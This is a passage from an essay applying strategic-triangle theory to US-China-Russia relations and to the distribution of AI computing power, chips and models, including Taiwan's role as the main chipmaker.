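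Russia's collapse in the 1990s is a clearer test. In Motin's ancient cases, whenever one of the three powers seemed about to fall, the other two rushed to seize its territory. Neither the United States nor China invaded Russia, and Washington helped pay to secure and dismantle Soviet warheads, but NATO admitted Moscow's former allies. Nuclear weapons seem to have protected Russia itself but not its sphere of influence.

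Countries with secure nuclear forces still want partners for other things, such as chips, markets and military bases. But they can be choosier about those partners, and can leave an alliance if their allies demand too much.

### Present-day triangles

Writers who apply Dittmer's patterns to the United States, China and Russia usually find two of the countries partnered against the third. Yagodka and Wang (2024), in *Interactive model of the China-US-Russia triangle relationship*, think American pressure on China and Russia has pushed them together. They find the partnership weaker in economics and technology, and suggest its basis could change if Western sanctions on Russia ended.

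Some Americans have hoped to repeat Nixon's success by winning Russia over against China. Motin thinks this would fail because Russia's main interests are in Europe, where the United States opposes it. If China collapsed, Russia would face American power in both Europe and Asia with no great power to help it. If American power receded, Russia would have to live with a dominant China but could become much stronger in Europe. The best counterargument is that Russia shares a long border with China, although Moscow has yet to act on this.

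The pattern has become less clear since 2024. President Trump met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Alaska in August 2025, and he met Xi twice in the autumn of 2026. China is close to Russia and is also setting up an AI incident channel with the United States. By Kissinger's looser standard, China may now be nearer to the pivot's position than the United States is. But a single label for each relationship is too simple, because relations can be good on one subject and bad on another. The United States, for example, restricts China's access to chips while negotiating with it about AI accidents.

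Dittmer's patterns fit AI itself much less well, because Russia has too little computing power for its switching sides to matter. On the figures Segal cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance, so even a coalition of every other country would fall short. Caplow would expect no coalition here. In a passage Shenoy quotes, Caplow says the weaker members can gain only by finding "some extraneous means" of inducing the strongest to join them. The United Arab Emirates did roughly this when it used its money and energy to get American AI.

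Comparing computing power may exaggerate the American lead, since the best Chinese models are only months behind. But China has not used those models to build a coalition. Russia and American allies can download them without giving Beijing anything in return. China's proposed export controls could give it more say over who gets future models.

Yu-Shan Wu (2017), in *Pivot, Hedger, or Partner*, argues that a smaller country caught between two competing great powers can befriend both, hedge between them or side with one. In AI, a country can hedge simply by buying American chips and running Chinese models on them, though Washington could object. A group of countries would find this harder. Dittmer notes that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, can act as a single power only when its members agree, and Europe has the same difficulty.

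Taiwan may be the most important third party, although it lacks full sovereignty and Beijing claims it as a province. In his chapter for Clark, Dittmer described it as a declining strategic and economic asset to the United States. Fifteen years later, it makes nearly all the leading AI chips, so neither Washington nor Beijing could easily do without it. Its value could fall again if manufacturers elsewhere learned to make the same chips.
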